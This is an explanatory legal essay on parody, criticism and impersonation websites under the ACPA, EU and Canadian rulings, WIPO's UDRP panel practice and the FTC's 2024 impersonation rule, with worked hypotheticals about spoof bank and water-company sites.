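Congress passed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act in 1999, after businesses complained that existing law did too little against people who registered trademarks as domain names for gain. Registrars gave out names on a first-come basis without checking for conflicts, as Holstein-Childress explains in *Lex Cyberus* (2004). Under the Act, a trademark owner must show that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, or dilutes a famous one, and that the holder had a bad-faith intent to profit from the mark. A court can order transfer of the name and award $1,000 to $100,000 per name, even without proof of loss.

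The Act lists nine factors that judges may consider when deciding whether the holder acted in bad faith. Four can help the holder:

- trademark or other rights of their own in the name;
- the name being their legal name or one people commonly call them by;
- earlier use of the name for a genuine business;
- genuine non-commercial or fair use of the mark on the site.

Four can count against the holder:

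- an intent to divert the owner's customers to a site that could harm the mark's goodwill, for gain or to disparage the mark, by creating confusion;
- an offer to sell the name for profit without having used it for a genuine business;
- false contact details at registration;
- a collection of names that match other people's marks.

The ninth factor is how distinctive and famous the mark is. A judge may weigh these factors as the case requires and may consider others. Under a safe harbour, a court cannot find bad faith if the holder believed, with reasonable grounds, that the use was fair or otherwise lawful.

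Nearly every factor weighed against Doughney. He had misled the registrar, invited an offer, had no rights in the name, and owned other names that resembled those of well-known people and groups. He also suggested that PETA "settle" with him, according to Quimbee's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Doughney*. Reason's *Tasty Animals* points out that Congress passed the Act years after his obviously fake site went online, but the Act also covers older registrations. The safe harbour did not help him because the judges would not apply it to someone who had acted even partly in bad faith.

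The Fourth Circuit found that Lamparello had no bad-faith intent to profit, because he had used the domain name for criticism, had not tried to sell it and had not collected domain names based on other people's marks.

The factor about offers to sell can count against people who never planned to sell anything. Lipton imagines a graduate who sets up a website to complain about a steakhouse. When the owner offers $500 for the address, the graduate replies offhandedly, "It would take a lot more than that", which a judge could read as the start of a negotiation. The factor about collecting names can similarly count against a satirist who tells an AI agent to register every available misspelling of her target's name.

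### A hoax with a political aim

In *Planned Parenthood v. Bucci* (1997), a federal court in New York ruled against Richard Bucci, an anti-abortion radio host who had registered plannedparenthood.com. His page welcomed visitors to the "Planned Parenthood Home Page" and then presented material from an anti-abortion book. Holstein-Childress cites the case for the rule that the First Amendment protects a mark used as part of a message, but not a mark used to identify who is speaking, as it was in Bucci's greeting.

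That reasoning would also have counted against the activists in *Koch Industries v. Does* (2011). In December 2010 an anonymous group calling itself Youth for Climate Truth put up a site at koch-inc.com that copied the look of the website of Koch Industries, an American conglomerate. It carried a fake press release announcing that the company would stop funding groups that deny climate change. The hoax depended on people believing it, at least briefly.

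Koch sued in Utah, where the hosting companies were based, and subpoenaed them for the activists' names. Judge Dale Kimball dismissed the case and quashed the subpoenas. He held that the Lanham Act regulates commercial speech and that the activists' message was political. The cybersquatting claim failed because the activists had no intent to profit. Koch also argued that they had violated its website's terms of use and computer-intrusion law by copying the site. Kimball rejected those claims because anyone could visit the pages.

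Under Kimball's approach, whether the hoax fooled anyone hardly matters in a trademark case, because the claim fails before the court considers confusion. The activists would probably have lost a parody defence under the Fourth Circuit's test, since neither the address nor the page showed that the site was a joke. The Utah ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind judges elsewhere. It concerned trademark, computer and contract claims, and it gives no immunity from laws that specifically forbid impersonation.

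### Canada: the airline and the complaint site

Jeremy Cooperstock, an engineering professor at McGill University in Montreal, had a bad experience with United Airlines in the 1990s and set up a website called Untied. It published complaints from passengers and staff, gave advice and let people submit their own complaints. United sued in 2012, after Cooperstock restyled Untied to resemble the airline's redesigned website. He later added a frown to the globe in his version of United's logo.

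In *United Airlines v. Cooperstock* (2017), Justice Michael Phelan of Canada's Federal Court ruled for the airline on both trademark and copyright. Cooperstock argued that his site, Untied, was non-commercial, but Canadian law does not require a service to make money. Phelan found that Untied's services to travellers, such as information and a place to complain, overlapped with United's. Some passengers had written to Untied believing it was the airline, and Phelan did not think Cooperstock's disclaimers were enough. He also found that Cooperstock had depreciated the goodwill in United's marks, roughly the Canadian equivalent of dilution.

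Canadian copyright law has an exception for parody, but the copying must also be fair. Phelan accepted that Untied was a parody in the legal sense but found the copying unfair. This was partly because Cooperstock had copied so much, and partly because Phelan thought his real aim was to punish United rather than to make people laugh.

That last reason is troubling because much satire aims to embarrass its target, and a judge who treats anger as evidence of unfairness will protect gentle satire better than harsh satire. The finding on confusion is easier to defend because Untied collected complaints from people who thought United would read them. A passenger who sends a complaint to the wrong place may lose time and perhaps the chance to make a claim.

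### Europe: copyright law and the comic book

Phelan took his definition of parody from a 2014 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In 2011 Johan Deckmyn, a member of the Belgian far-right party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars whose cover imitated a *Suske en Wiske* comic book. The cover showed the mayor of Ghent throwing coins to people, some of them veiled and dark-skinned. The heirs of the comic's creator sued for copyright infringement.

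The CJEU held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. *Parody (and freedom of expression) as a defence to trade mark infringement* (Nagk, Henry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court declined to require that a parody be original in any other way, appear to come from someone other than the original author, be about the work it copies, or name its source. A national court must still fairly balance the interests of the copyright owner and the parodist, and the comic artist's heirs had a legitimate interest in keeping the comic from being associated with a discriminatory message.

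This definition is broad enough to cover someone who uses one company's design to joke about something else. EU trademark law has no equivalent exception. The owner of a mark with a reputation can object to a use that exploits or harms that reputation, even if nobody is confused, unless the user has "due cause". EU law also lets member states extend this protection to uses that do not distinguish goods or services, and Belgium has done so. A political party that sells nothing can therefore face a trademark claim there.

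### Europe: the IKEA plan

In November 2022 Vlaams Belang presented a plan to cut immigration under the name "IKEA-PLAN", from the Dutch for "Immigration Really Can Be Different". It illustrated the plan with signs corresponding to IKEA's trademarks and with figures like those in IKEA's assembly instructions. IKEA sued Vrijheidsfonds, the association that ran the campaign and had also been a party to the comic-book case. Vrijheidsfonds admitted that it had used IKEA's reputation to strengthen its message, but argued that political expression and parody gave it due cause. The Belgian court asked the CJEU whether they could be due cause.

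The answer came on 8 September 2026. Freedom of expression can amount to due cause, but simply invoking it is not enough, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-298/23* (2026). The user has to give specific reasons for using the mark and show that they outweigh the owner's rights and interests. The national court must consider:

- whether the user acted in good faith, which is the case in particular when the message concerns the mark, its owner, or the owner's products or business practices;
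- whether the use contributes to a debate of public interest;
- how intensively and widely the user employed the mark, and by what methods;
- how much harm the owner suffers, including any impression that it agrees with the message.

The judges thought Vrijheidsfonds had probably failed this test, because it used the marks only to benefit from their reputation and spread a political message further, but they left the final decision to the Belgian court. The Brussels Times headline *Vlaams Belang's IKEA campaign runs afoul of European law* is therefore a little premature, though the article says the Belgian courts will decide.

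The CJEU's ruling makes the target of the joke much more important in trademark law than in copyright law. If Leakmere's owner copied the logo of a famous European water company to mock its leaks, she would be commenting on that company and would have a good claim to be acting in good faith. If she used the same logo to mock the government's immigration policy, her joke could still meet the copyright definition of parody, but she would struggle to show due cause. The CJEU's test is stricter than that of the Arizona judge in the Bad Spaniels case, who accepted any humorous contrast with the famous brand.

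The test also favours companies that avoid politics. The judges said that a false impression of support matters more when the owner's values include neutrality between parties, and most large retailers would describe themselves as neutral. A satirist can argue that no sensible voter thinks IKEA wrote an asylum policy. That would be a strong argument in an American confusion case, but in Belgium the owner of a famous mark does not have to prove confusion.

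### National differences and the AIPPI study

AIPPI, an international association of intellectual-property specialists, chose parody in trademark law as one of its study questions for 2026. In guidelines written before the IKEA ruling, Nagk and colleagues found no treaty that expressly recognises parody as a defence, and they found clear differences between countries.

In 2008 France's highest civil court ruled for Greenpeace, whose environmental campaign used a logo that spelled Esso as "E$$O". In 2011 the Delhi High Court refused to stop *Turtle v Tata*, an online game in which Greenpeace used the Tata logo to criticise the company's environmental record. In 2017 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice protected a non-commercial blog that criticised a famous newspaper and punned on its name.

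Courts in these and other countries are less tolerant of parody on goods. In 2021 the Brazilian court ruled against a drink called João Andante, a Portuguese translation of Johnnie Walker. In 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected "PUDEL", a clothing mark with a leaping poodle in place of Puma's cat. Japan has no parody exception, but the watch brand Frank Miura kept its registration in 2016 because judges thought its name was not similar enough to Franck Muller.

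In 2016, Finland's Market Court held that Finnish trademark law has no parody exception for commercial use. The case concerned a song and music video that used the name "Wunderboy" and a logo like the spruce tree of the Wunderbaum air freshener. The court found that the video, which combined drinking with driving, harmed Wunderbaum's reputation.

In 2002, AIPPI resolved that courts should analyse parody like any other trademark use. In 2005, it accepted freedom of expression as a defence in exceptional circumstances. In 2015, it said that a defence should be available for parody or free expression, and that the person invoking it should bear the burden of proof. The CJEU has now also placed the burden on that person.

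AIPPI asked its members to work towards new resolutions for its congress in Hamburg on 7–10 October 2026. After the congress, it announced its new leadership on its *News & Reports* page but did not announce a parody resolution, so it is unclear whether the delegates adopted one.

### When the joke arrives, and what the page asks for

Most of these outcomes depend on how soon people could tell that the copy was not genuine, and on what it asked them for.

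| Copy | When people could tell | What it sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| peta.org | On reading the page | Visits to commercial sites, and perhaps an offer for the name | PETA got the name |
| fallwell.com | On reading the page | Agreement with its argument | Lamparello kept the name |
| plannedparenthood.com | After the welcome message | Readers for a book | Bucci lost |
| koch-inc.com | Perhaps only when the company denied it | Attention for a political demand | The activists won |
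| Untied | Some passengers did not notice | Complaints from travellers | Cooperstock lost |
| E$$O | At once, from the logo | Support for a campaign | Greenpeace won |
| IKEA-PLAN | Almost at once | Political support | IKEA is likely to win, but the Belgian court must decide |

The timing of the reveal matters most when a parody site collects something from its visitors. Cooperstock charged nobody, but people gave him their complaints because they mistook his site for United's, and an account number or a password would have been more valuable than a complaint. The Koch activists fooled people for longer than Lamparello did and still won, because they asked readers for nothing and the American judge required commercial speech for the trademark claims. They might have lost in Canada, where a free service can infringe a trademark.

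The IKEA plan is in legal difficulty because Vlaams Belang used the company's reputation to talk about an unrelated subject. Neither earlier explanation applies, since few people would have mistaken a party's asylum policy for a furniture catalogue and the party was not selling anything.

When AI software builds a spoof site from a screenshot of a real homepage, it may copy a newsletter box, login button or complaint form without being told to. These features request information from visitors before they have read the jokes. Removing them does not weaken the satire, and it leaves a court with much less to hold against the site's creator.

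## How domain-name panels decide parody and criticism cases

A company that only wants a web address back can take its complaint to a private panel instead of a court. Anyone who registers an address ending in .com, .org or another general suffix accepts the UDRP in the contract with the registrar, and so agrees that a panel may take the address away. ICANN, which oversees the domain-name system, adopted the policy in 1999 on the advice of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that also appoints panels.

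Earlier decisions do not bind later panels. To make results more predictable, WIPO publishes the *Overview*, a guide to the views that most panellists share. Nearly every decision cites it, as WIPO noted when it released version 3.1 in February 2026. The guide does not bind panellists either, but it matters more to a satirist facing a complaint than most trademark statutes, because panels increasingly avoid national law.

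To win, the complainant has to prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no right or legitimate interest in the domain name, and that the registrant both registered and used it in bad faith.

### Similarity and the need for a trademark

The similarity test is easy to meet. A panellist compares the trademark with the address and asks whether the mark is recognisable in it. The suffix does not count, and the panellist usually ignores the website. Unlike an American judge in a confusion case, the panellist does not consider who the likely visitors are or how carefully they look.

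Adding an insult does not help at this stage, because an address like trademarksucks.com still contains the trademark. WIPO explains that cybersquatters could otherwise escape the policy by adding "sucks" to every name they took. Misspellings, abbreviations and plays on the mark can count too. In a 2022 case over hbznews.com, which attacked the electric-scooter company Helbiz, the panellist recognised the company's name in the letters "hbz".

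The complainant still needs a trademark, however famous they are. A politician or business leader who has never used their name as a brand will probably fail, and a pending trademark application is not enough on its own. In 2022, the estate of Sheldon Solow, a New York property developer, complained about four addresses that mocked him and his art foundation. According to DomainGang's *Inaccessible art foundation filed UDRP to get 4 domains hosting parody*, the panellist found that the addresses "effectively impersonate" Solow and the foundation, but the parodist kept all four because the estate had not proved trademark rights in either name.

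### Fair use: the address first, then the page

Most parody cases depend on whether the registrant has a legitimate interest in the name. The UDRP gives three examples of such an interest. The registrant may have used the name for a genuine business before the dispute, or may be commonly known by it. The third example, which covers parody and criticism, is a legitimate non-commercial or fair use without intent to mislead consumers for commercial gain or to tarnish the trademark. The complainant must make an initial case that the registrant has no legitimate interest, and the registrant must then produce evidence of one.

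Section 2.5 of the Overview sets out how panels judge fairness. They start with the address. An added place name, or a word such as "online" or "buy", tends to suggest that the trademark owner runs the site. An added "sucks" suggests the opposite. Many words fall in between. The Overview's examples include "parts", "tours" and "campaign", which could appear in the owner's own address or in somebody else's. For these, panels look at the wider facts, and WIPO lists eight questions that they ask:

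- Is the registrant using the site for a legitimate purpose, or is that purpose a pretext for gain?
- Does the site fit a wider pattern of honest activity by the registrant, online or offline?
- Can visitors tell that the trademark owner does not run the site, from its look, its content or a prominent disclaimer?
- Has the registrant avoided collecting addresses that match trademarks?
- Where appropriate, does the site link prominently to the owner's real site?
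- If people send the registrant emails meant for the owner, does the registrant tell them?
- Is the site about the owner of the trademark in the address, and not about a competitor, an industry or someone else?
- Does the registrant reasonably believe that what the site says about the owner is true and well founded?

Panels ask what the site is about, which favours a parody that mocks the company it imitates over one that uses a company's name to mock somebody else. The EU's top court made a similar distinction in the IKEA case.

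The question about truth is poorly suited to parody, because a satirist who writes "more than half our water reaches someone" doesn't believe it in the way a reviewer believes a complaint about a late delivery. The sensible reading is that the satirist must honestly hold the grievance behind the joke, in this case that the company leaks too much.

### An honest critic with the exact name

Section 2.6 deals with criticism sites. The 2026 edition gave critics more room in some respects and less in others.

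| Point | 2017 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| What the criticism must be | Genuine and non-commercial | Genuine, meaning that it does not hide another motive |
| Whether the criticism is true | No guidance | Panels do not judge accuracy or defamation, only whether the motive is genuine |
| Exact name, honest non-commercial criticism | Panels tend to rule against the critic, though some have let American critics of American targets keep the name | Panels tend to rule against the critic, and most are moving away from special treatment for American disputes |
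| Name plus a derogatory word | Critics tend to keep it if the site is non-commercial, fair and not misleading; a little incidental commerce may be acceptable | Critics tend to keep it if the site is fair and not misleading; a degree of commerce may be acceptable |

WIPO reports that panels have "increasingly found" that the right to criticise does not necessarily extend to registering a domain name identical to the trademark. Panels see an "impermissible risk of user confusion through impersonation" even where the speech is genuine and noncommercial. In fan-site cases, they have added that someone who holds an identical name prevents the trademark owner from using it for email.

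The same view applies to misspelled names. A WIPO panel following the guide would probably take fallwell.com away from Christopher Lamparello, although an American appeals court let him keep it.

For years, some panellists thought that a critic could never use someone else's trademark as a web address, while others, influenced by American law, allowed it for a genuine non-commercial site. In a 2019 case over doverdownsnews.com, the panellist proposed a compromise known as the impersonation test, which turns on whether the public would think from the address that the trademark owner had authorised the site or was affiliated with it. Sekiewicz describes the test in *How Should Panels Approach Free Speech Cases?*, in a digest for the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain-name owners. The panellist ordered the transfer of the domain. He accepted that a court with more evidence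 might reach a different result, but thought that panels needed a rule that was easy to apply and did not depend on who was hearing the case.

In a 2022 case over momsdemand.org, another panellist, Georges Nahitchevansky, supported the test but refused to rely on it alone. Moms Demand Action campaigns against gun violence in the United States, and its official address is momsdemandaction.org. Steve Coffman registered the shorter address in 2021 and pointed it at a page on another site that offered files for 3D-printed gun parts, including a part embossed with "Moms Demand Action". In an informal reply to the complaint, he said he was parodying the organisation.

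The panellist, Nahitchevansky, worried that a strict impersonation test would burden American critics, because some federal courts protect non-commercial criticism even at an exact-name address. He treated the test as one factor, along with whether the criticism was genuine, any commercial purpose, the wording of the address and any disclaimer. The respondent, Coffman, still lost because Nahitchevansky could find no parody. Nothing in the address signalled a joke, and the page contained no criticism or commentary.

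That is a little ungenerous, since a gun-control group's slogan on a gun part is a joke that both sides of the gun-control debate would understand. But the joke was on the part, and someone who typed the address looking for the campaign would have found a site offering gun parts. Coffman could have made his point at an address that showed his opinion.

Zak Muscovitch, the association's general counsel, commented in the same digest that Coffman would have lost under either approach. He thought the choice mattered more for hbznews.com, which openly attacked Helbiz and had a link at the bottom to a statement that the site was "unofficial". The panellist, Assen Alexiev, called the disclaimer inadequate and saw a bait-and-switch, because the address suggested company news but the site delivered criticism. Muscovitch replied that no reasonable visitor would think Helbiz had published attacks on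 itself. His argument is strong as far as the page goes, but the address had already drawn visitors in by the time they read it. Both doverdownsnews.com and hbznews.com could also easily pass for the companies' own news pages, so "news" is a poor choice of word for a critic's address.

Registrants sometimes keep exact or nearly exact names. The Overview's list of cases includes one from 2014, in which a critic of an American bank kept mufgunionbankna.com, and one from 2021, in which a registrant kept scrumsalliance.org. That address adds one letter to the name of the Scrum Alliance, which certifies people in a method of managing projects. Alexiev later described the site as a "pure parody". A satirist could still cite the 2021 case, but it will persuade fewer panellists now that WIPO has dropped its sentence about the American exception.

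### Adding a critical word

Critics are much more likely to keep a domain name that contains a derogatory word. They kept sermosucks.com, aimed at an online community for doctors, and fuck3cx.com, aimed at a maker of business phone software. Another critic kept phantomfireworksscams.com. *Criticism website sets off domain name fireworks* (World Trademark Review, 2022) notes that the site was clearly critical and did not imitate the company's own.

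The word does not have to be an insult. *US film financier loses to gripe site* (Seager and Bian, 2022) describes a site at doesryankavanaughlooklikeharveyweinstein.com that repeated the question in banners and added unflattering material about Kavanaugh. A three-member panel let the owner keep it. In 2021 the registrant of nevereverfx.com said the site warned the public about fraud. According to World Trademark Review's *Transferring a parody domain name?* (2021), the panel found that the site passed the impersonation test.

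A rude domain name doesn't guarantee that its registrant will keep it. The Overview lists wal-martsucks.com and mobileminisucks.com among the names that companies won, and Michelin also won michelincrapper.com. Panels check whether the criticism is a pretext for something else, such as selling the address to its target, so the registrant of a "sucks" address with no criticism behind it has a weak case.

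The clearest recent example of a protected domain name is corruptrandazza.com. Marc Randazza, an American lawyer who often handles free-speech cases, had obtained court orders for clients against Don Karl Juravin. Juravin registered the domain in November 2020. His site was titled "CORRUPT MARC RANDAZZA" in large bold type, followed by a statement that it was not affiliated with Randazza and several pages summarizing complaints against him.

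Randazza complained to WIPO in 2025 and lost. The panellist, Lawrence Nodine, found that the word "corrupt" and the very critical content kept visitors from thinking Randazza was behind the site, according to Raheja's *Panel*, a later digest from the same association. The Overview lists the case as a transfer, but this appears to be a mistake, since Raheja and the domain-name consultant Steve Levy both report that Nodine denied the complaint.

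### Tarnishment and commercial gain

Randazza also argued that the site tarnished his trademark and contained false accusations. Nodine replied that fair-use criticism is not tarnishment under the UDRP, even if it is libellous, and that a libel claim belongs in court. In *The UDRP Is Not The Place To Judge Criticism Websites*, Levy advises brand owners to take careful note.

Panels therefore interpret tarnishment much more narrowly than the Arizona judge who banned the Bad Spaniels toy did. Most criticism links a brand with something unpleasant, so if panels treated every such link as tarnishment, the policy's fair use protection would exclude most criticism.

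WIPO, by contrast, defines commercial gain broadly, including reputational and bargaining advantages even if they can't be priced. Randazza made this argument too, claiming that Juravin wanted to pressure him into dropping clients, but Nodine thought any such benefit "too indirect and remote". Under the broad definition, a strict panellist could find that almost any satirist sought commercial gain, because a successful joke brings its author attention, which is a kind of reputation. It would be fairer to ask whether the benefit comes from visitors' confusion. A comedian whose audience grows because people enjoy the site has not taken anything from the trademark owner.

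Advertising makes the defence harder, though panels have allowed some sites to raise money towards hosting costs.

### Disclaimers, and two cases about .ai addresses

A disclaimer helps most if visitors see it early and it was there before the dispute. Two decisions from October 2025 show that it helps little otherwise.

In the first, Noam Cohen defended whatsapp.ai as a non-commercial guide to AI apps. He said the title, "What's App (AI)?", played on the phrase "what's up?". DomainGang's *WhatsApp.ai* reprints the full decision by the panellist, Adam Taylor. In October 2024 the address had led to a list of AI apps. When WhatsApp complained in July 2025, the page showed only "WhatsApp AI Coming soon…", and a week later it showed the name of a security research firm, a change Cohen never explained.

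Cohen relied heavily on a prominent disclaimer, but it was part of a plan for a future site, and his earlier list of apps had no disclaimer. Taylor wanted dated evidence that Cohen had made preparations before the complaint, and considered the plan a defensive move. He asked why someone writing about "what apps" use AI had not registered whatapps.ai. He also found that Cohen had benefited from traffic intended for WhatsApp, whether or not visitors later realised their mistake. This reasoning is close to the theory of initial-interest confusion, which the American appeals court refused to apply to a critic in Lamparello's case.

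Taylor added that proposing a disclaimer amounted to admitting that users might be confused. If that were a general rule, a satirist would be at a disadvantage whether she included a disclaimer or left it out. But WIPO lists a clear disclaimer as a factor in the registrant's favour. The remark makes more sense as a comment on Cohen, whose other explanations Taylor did not believe.

The second decision, WIPO's *Beggars Group Limited v. Lo Fang (Matthew Jordan Hemerlein)*, concerned beggars.ai. Hemerlein, who records music as Lo Fang, had fallen out with a label belonging to the British music company Beggars Group. According to the decision, his homepage offered the company's artists an AI service to help them "protect and reclaim ownership of their creative work" and promoted his new single. His criticism of the company was on an inner page. After he learned of the complaint, he removed the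 advertising and added a disclaimer.

Hemerlein's grievance was probably real, since he supplied evidence of disputes over royalties and lyrics. Alexiev, who had also decided the Helbiz case, nevertheless concluded that Hemerlein had used it as a pretext to advertise. He ordered the transfer because the address did not suggest criticism and the changes came too late. Hemerlein would have had a much better case if the complaints about the label had filled the homepage from the start, though the bare name would still have counted against him.

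Neither panellist had to consider whether software had written or designed a page. But AI makes Taylor's demand for dated evidence more important, because a registrant can now produce a complete site, with jokes, disclaimer and editorial policy, on the day a complaint arrives. A satirist who wants a panel to believe that the joke came first should keep early drafts and publish promptly.

### Bad faith in registration and in use

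The UDRP gives examples of bad faith, such as registering a name to sell it to the trademark owner, disrupting a competitor, or attracting visitors for gain by confusing them about who is behind the site. The complainant has to show that the registrant both acquired and used the name in bad faith.

In 2025 the Georgia Department of Transportation, which uses the initials GDOT, complained about gdot.com, which led to a page for massage services with the slogan "Girls Delivered on Time". The registrant, a Californian, did not reply. The panellist accepted that the department had used its initials long before anyone registered the address in 2003, but Raheja reports that the panellist could not find it more likely than not that the registrant had the department in mind. The complaint failed, even though the use was unflattering to the department.

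Critics and parodists cannot use that defence because they plainly had their target in mind. They have to show that they targeted it for an acceptable reason. In the fireworks case, the panel reasoned that a registrant with a legitimate interest in criticising the company could not also be acting in bad faith. In most parody disputes, the decision on legitimate interest therefore also settles the question of bad faith.

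### One parody of a bank at three addresses

Suppose Brackenford Bank has registered its name as a trademark, and one of its customers dislikes its fees. She gives an AI website builder a screenshot of the bank's homepage and has it write a parody with the headline "Your savings are in a better place". The page sells nothing and has a disclaimer just below the headline. The software has also copied the bank's login box, which does nothing when someone types in it. She could publish the page at any of three addresses, and a panel would find each of them confusingly similar to the bank's trademark.

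She would probably lose a case over **brackenford.org**. A panellist who applied the impersonation test strictly could rule against her on the address alone, because it consists only of the bank's name. A panellist who preferred the wider approach would also read the page, where the early disclaimer, the lack of any commercial purpose and jokes that are plainly about the bank would count in her favour. But the copied design would count against her, as would the risk of customers sending private emails to the domain. She could cite mufgunionbankna.com, but relying on it would be risky.

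She would probably win if she used **brackenfordsucks.com**. No bank would describe itself that way, so visitors who had seen the address would learn little more from the disclaimer. The copied design matters less for the same reason. She could still lose if she offered to sell the address to the bank, or if the login box stored what people typed.

The page would do worst at **brackenfordlogin.com**, because customers would take "login" to mean that they should enter their password there. WIPO records a similar combination in a WhatsApp complaint from late 2025, with invitations to log in, the company's green and white colours, a logo like its own and no disclaimer. Adding a word that merely sounds like part of the service can also be enough for a transfer. WIPO lists janitoraichat.com, which added "chat" to the name of an AI chatbot service, among the transferred names.

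The customer might say "login" is part of the joke because the bank's login page never works. The panellist could ask, as Taylor did over whatsapp.ai, why she had not chosen a name that made her point. A name such as brackenfordlockout.com would have made the same joke without encouraging anyone to type a password.

### Toby Morton's address as an open case

The Brackenford example assumes one trademark and one owner. Toby Morton's trumpkennedycenter.org is more complicated, because two different parties might complain about it.

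The Kennedy Center could rely on its older name if it proved trademark rights in it, and Donald Trump's businesses could rely on their trademarks in his surname. Neither would be likely to succeed by relying on "Trump Kennedy Center" itself, given the court order against the trademark applications for it. WIPO treats an address that combines two owners' marks as confusingly similar to each mark. One owner can file a complaint with the other's consent. When an owner has filed without that consent, some panels have ordered a transfer without affecting the other owner's rights, and a few have cancelled the address.

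The renaming weakened Morton's claim to a legitimate interest in the address. It was a joke or a prediction when he bought it, but it then became the actual name of a real place. Panels tend to judge a registrant's interest at the time of the complaint, so the May 2026 ruling that reversed the renaming helps him. His position would worsen if the trustees restored the name.

A panellist who looked mainly at the address would probably order a transfer, since nothing in it suggests a joke and .org is a natural suffix for an arts centre. One who followed Nahitchevansky would read on to the Epstein Dancers and find satire about the institution and man named in the address. The site's solemn opening hurts Morton's case, and a disclaimer above it would help him with a panel but weaken the joke somewhat. If he holds similar addresses for other public figures, a panellist applying WIPO's questions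 could see either a pattern of taking trademarks or a body of honest satirical work that this site fits.

Morton's best argument is about bad faith. Complainants can seldom prove bad faith when the domain registration came before the trademark. The usual exception is for buyers who anticipate a new brand and try to profit from it, for example by registering the combined name of two merging companies. Morton did anticipate the new name, but his purpose seems to have been mockery. The centre's older name existed in 2025, and he obviously knew it, so the centre would have to show that he wanted to profit from people mistaking his page for its own.

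He should therefore keep the address if the panel considers what is on his page, but could well lose it if the panel considers only the domain name. Since both sides are American, the loser could also go to federal court.

### Judging speech on paper

Panels decide these disputes without the usual tools of a court, such as discovery, which lets one side force the other to hand over documents. The rules provide for a single round of written arguments, and witnesses are not normally questioned. CircleID (2022) published a critique questioning how a panellist could tell criticism from abuse, and whether the UDRP was a suitable place to try. The critique concerned a dispute between two American parties in which the panel rejected a site's commentary as "derogatory" and "indefensible and unproven abuse".

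WIPO's 2026 guidance steers panels away from questions of truth. Nodine took the same view in Randazza's case, leaving truth to a court that can examine evidence and witnesses. But panellists must still decide under the guidance whether a critic's motive is genuine, and motive is often harder to judge on paper than truth. Cohen and Hemerlein lost largely because the panellists did not believe what they said about their motives. The records of their changing websites justified that disbelief fairly well, but an honest satirist with fewer records might be unable to prove a genuine motive.

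The process can also reveal the identity of an anonymous critic or satirist, even if the complaint is baseless and the critic wins. The registrar gives WIPO the registrant's name, and WIPO passes it to the complainant. In comments that WIPO published for a review of the UDRP, the owner of a criticism site said that his target, the Family Policy Foundation, had learned who he was this way. He kept his domain name and nobody harassed him, but the fear made him hesitate to defend himself. WIPO notes that in a 2025 case, the complainant had sued the anonymous author of a criticism site for defamation in New York before the UDRP process revealed the author's identity.

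Defenders of the UDRP reply that registrants can still go to court. A registrar normally waits ten business days before carrying out a transfer, and a registrant who sues in time can delay the transfer until the court decides. The Dover Downs panellist relied on this safeguard when he chose a simple rule and left harder factual disputes to judges.

Muscovitch thinks this reply is too easy, because some registrants cannot afford a lawsuit and others live in countries where the law gives them no claim against a panel's decision. He would prefer that panels protect doubtful speech and leave the trademark owner to sue. His argument is most convincing for addresses that contain a critical word, where few people are misled and the company usually has more money than the critic. It is weaker for an address that is a bank's exact name, because customers may send emails meant for the bank to a stranger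 while the lawsuit runs, and the critic can publish the same jokes at another address.

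## Rules against impersonation and fraud

A domain-name panel can take brackenfordlogin.com away from its registrant, but it cannot refund a customer who typed a password there. In the United States, refunds are partly the responsibility of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, whose rule against impersonating governments and businesses took effect on 1 April 2024. Some states also treat online impersonation as a crime, and federal prosecutors can seize websites.

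### What the federal rule forbids

Under the rule the FTC published in the Federal Register (2024), nobody may "materially and falsely pose as" a government body, a business or one of its officers, or materially misrepresent that they are affiliated with such a body or endorsed by it. Businesses include non-profit organisations, and officers include ordinary employees and agents. Posing can be implied, so a caller who says only "card member services" can break the rule.

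The FTC's examples of web addresses that would count as impersonation include ntyimes.com, carnegiehall.tixsales.com and rnicrosoft.com, where "r" and "n" together look like an "m". The FTC also gave the example of using a business's mark on a website without authorisation. Read alone, that example would cover the Leakmere joke page and many other parodies.

The rule applies only when the false pose is "in or affecting commerce" and material, which the rule defines as likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services.

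The FTC's 2022 draft had neither limit. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a non-profit, objected that the draft, read literally, would make it illegal to attend a Halloween party dressed as a Microsoft executive. William MacLeod, another commenter, pointed out that an impersonation can be false without being believable. Others asked for an explicit exemption for parody.

The FTC added the two limits instead of exempting parody. In its explanation, it says that the rule does not cover impersonation in connection with "political or other non-commercial speech", and that the changes should resolve the concern about parody. But the word "parody" appears only in the explanation, not in the rule itself. A parodist who sells something has to rely on the general test for deception, which is whether the copy would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them as consumers.

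This test separates the three Leakmere pages fairly well. The joke page is non-commercial, so it falls outside the rule. The mugs are commercial, so the satirist would have to argue that reasonable buyers don't think the water company made or approved them. The refund form is the kind of page the FTC meant the rule to cover. The rule would also not cover the Koch Industries hoax, since it was political and sold nothing.

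### Refunds, penalties and intent

The Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibited impersonating a business to cheat consumers, but the rule made it easier for the FTC to recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency had long used to obtain refunds did not allow them. Without a rule, the FTC must first win a final order to stop the conduct and then prove fraud or dishonesty in a second case. When someone breaks a rule, the FTC can ask a federal court for refunds straight away.

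Refunds do not depend on what the impersonator knew, but to obtain civil penalties the FTC has to show that the defendant knew the conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances made this obvious. The maximum penalty is $53,088, which *FTC Enforcement Priorities* (2026), by the law firm AGG, describes as applying per violation, per day.

An industry group that fights online abuse wanted the FTC to limit the rule to people with "clear intent and specific knowledge", as in criminal law. The FTC refused because the Act contains no such requirement.

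### Enforcement so far

In the rule's first year the FTC brought five cases under it. By October 2026 it had brought 14 in total and obtained more than $80 million for consumers, according to *Fake FTC Websites Target Unsuspecting Consumers* (Mendoza, 2026).

Nearly all the defendants the FTC has named were selling something or collecting money. Superior Servicing allegedly pretended to have ties to the Department of Education and took millions from people with student loans. Blackstone Legal allegedly collected debts that did not exist. In April 2026 the FTC sued Innovative Partners, accusing it of posing as the government and as large insurers to sell health plans. The FTC (2026) announced another suit on 22 October, over a government-impersonation scheme with deceptive advertisements and fake reviews. None of the named cases looks like an attempt at parody, so there is little support from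 the rule's first two and a half years for the fear that it would catch parodists.

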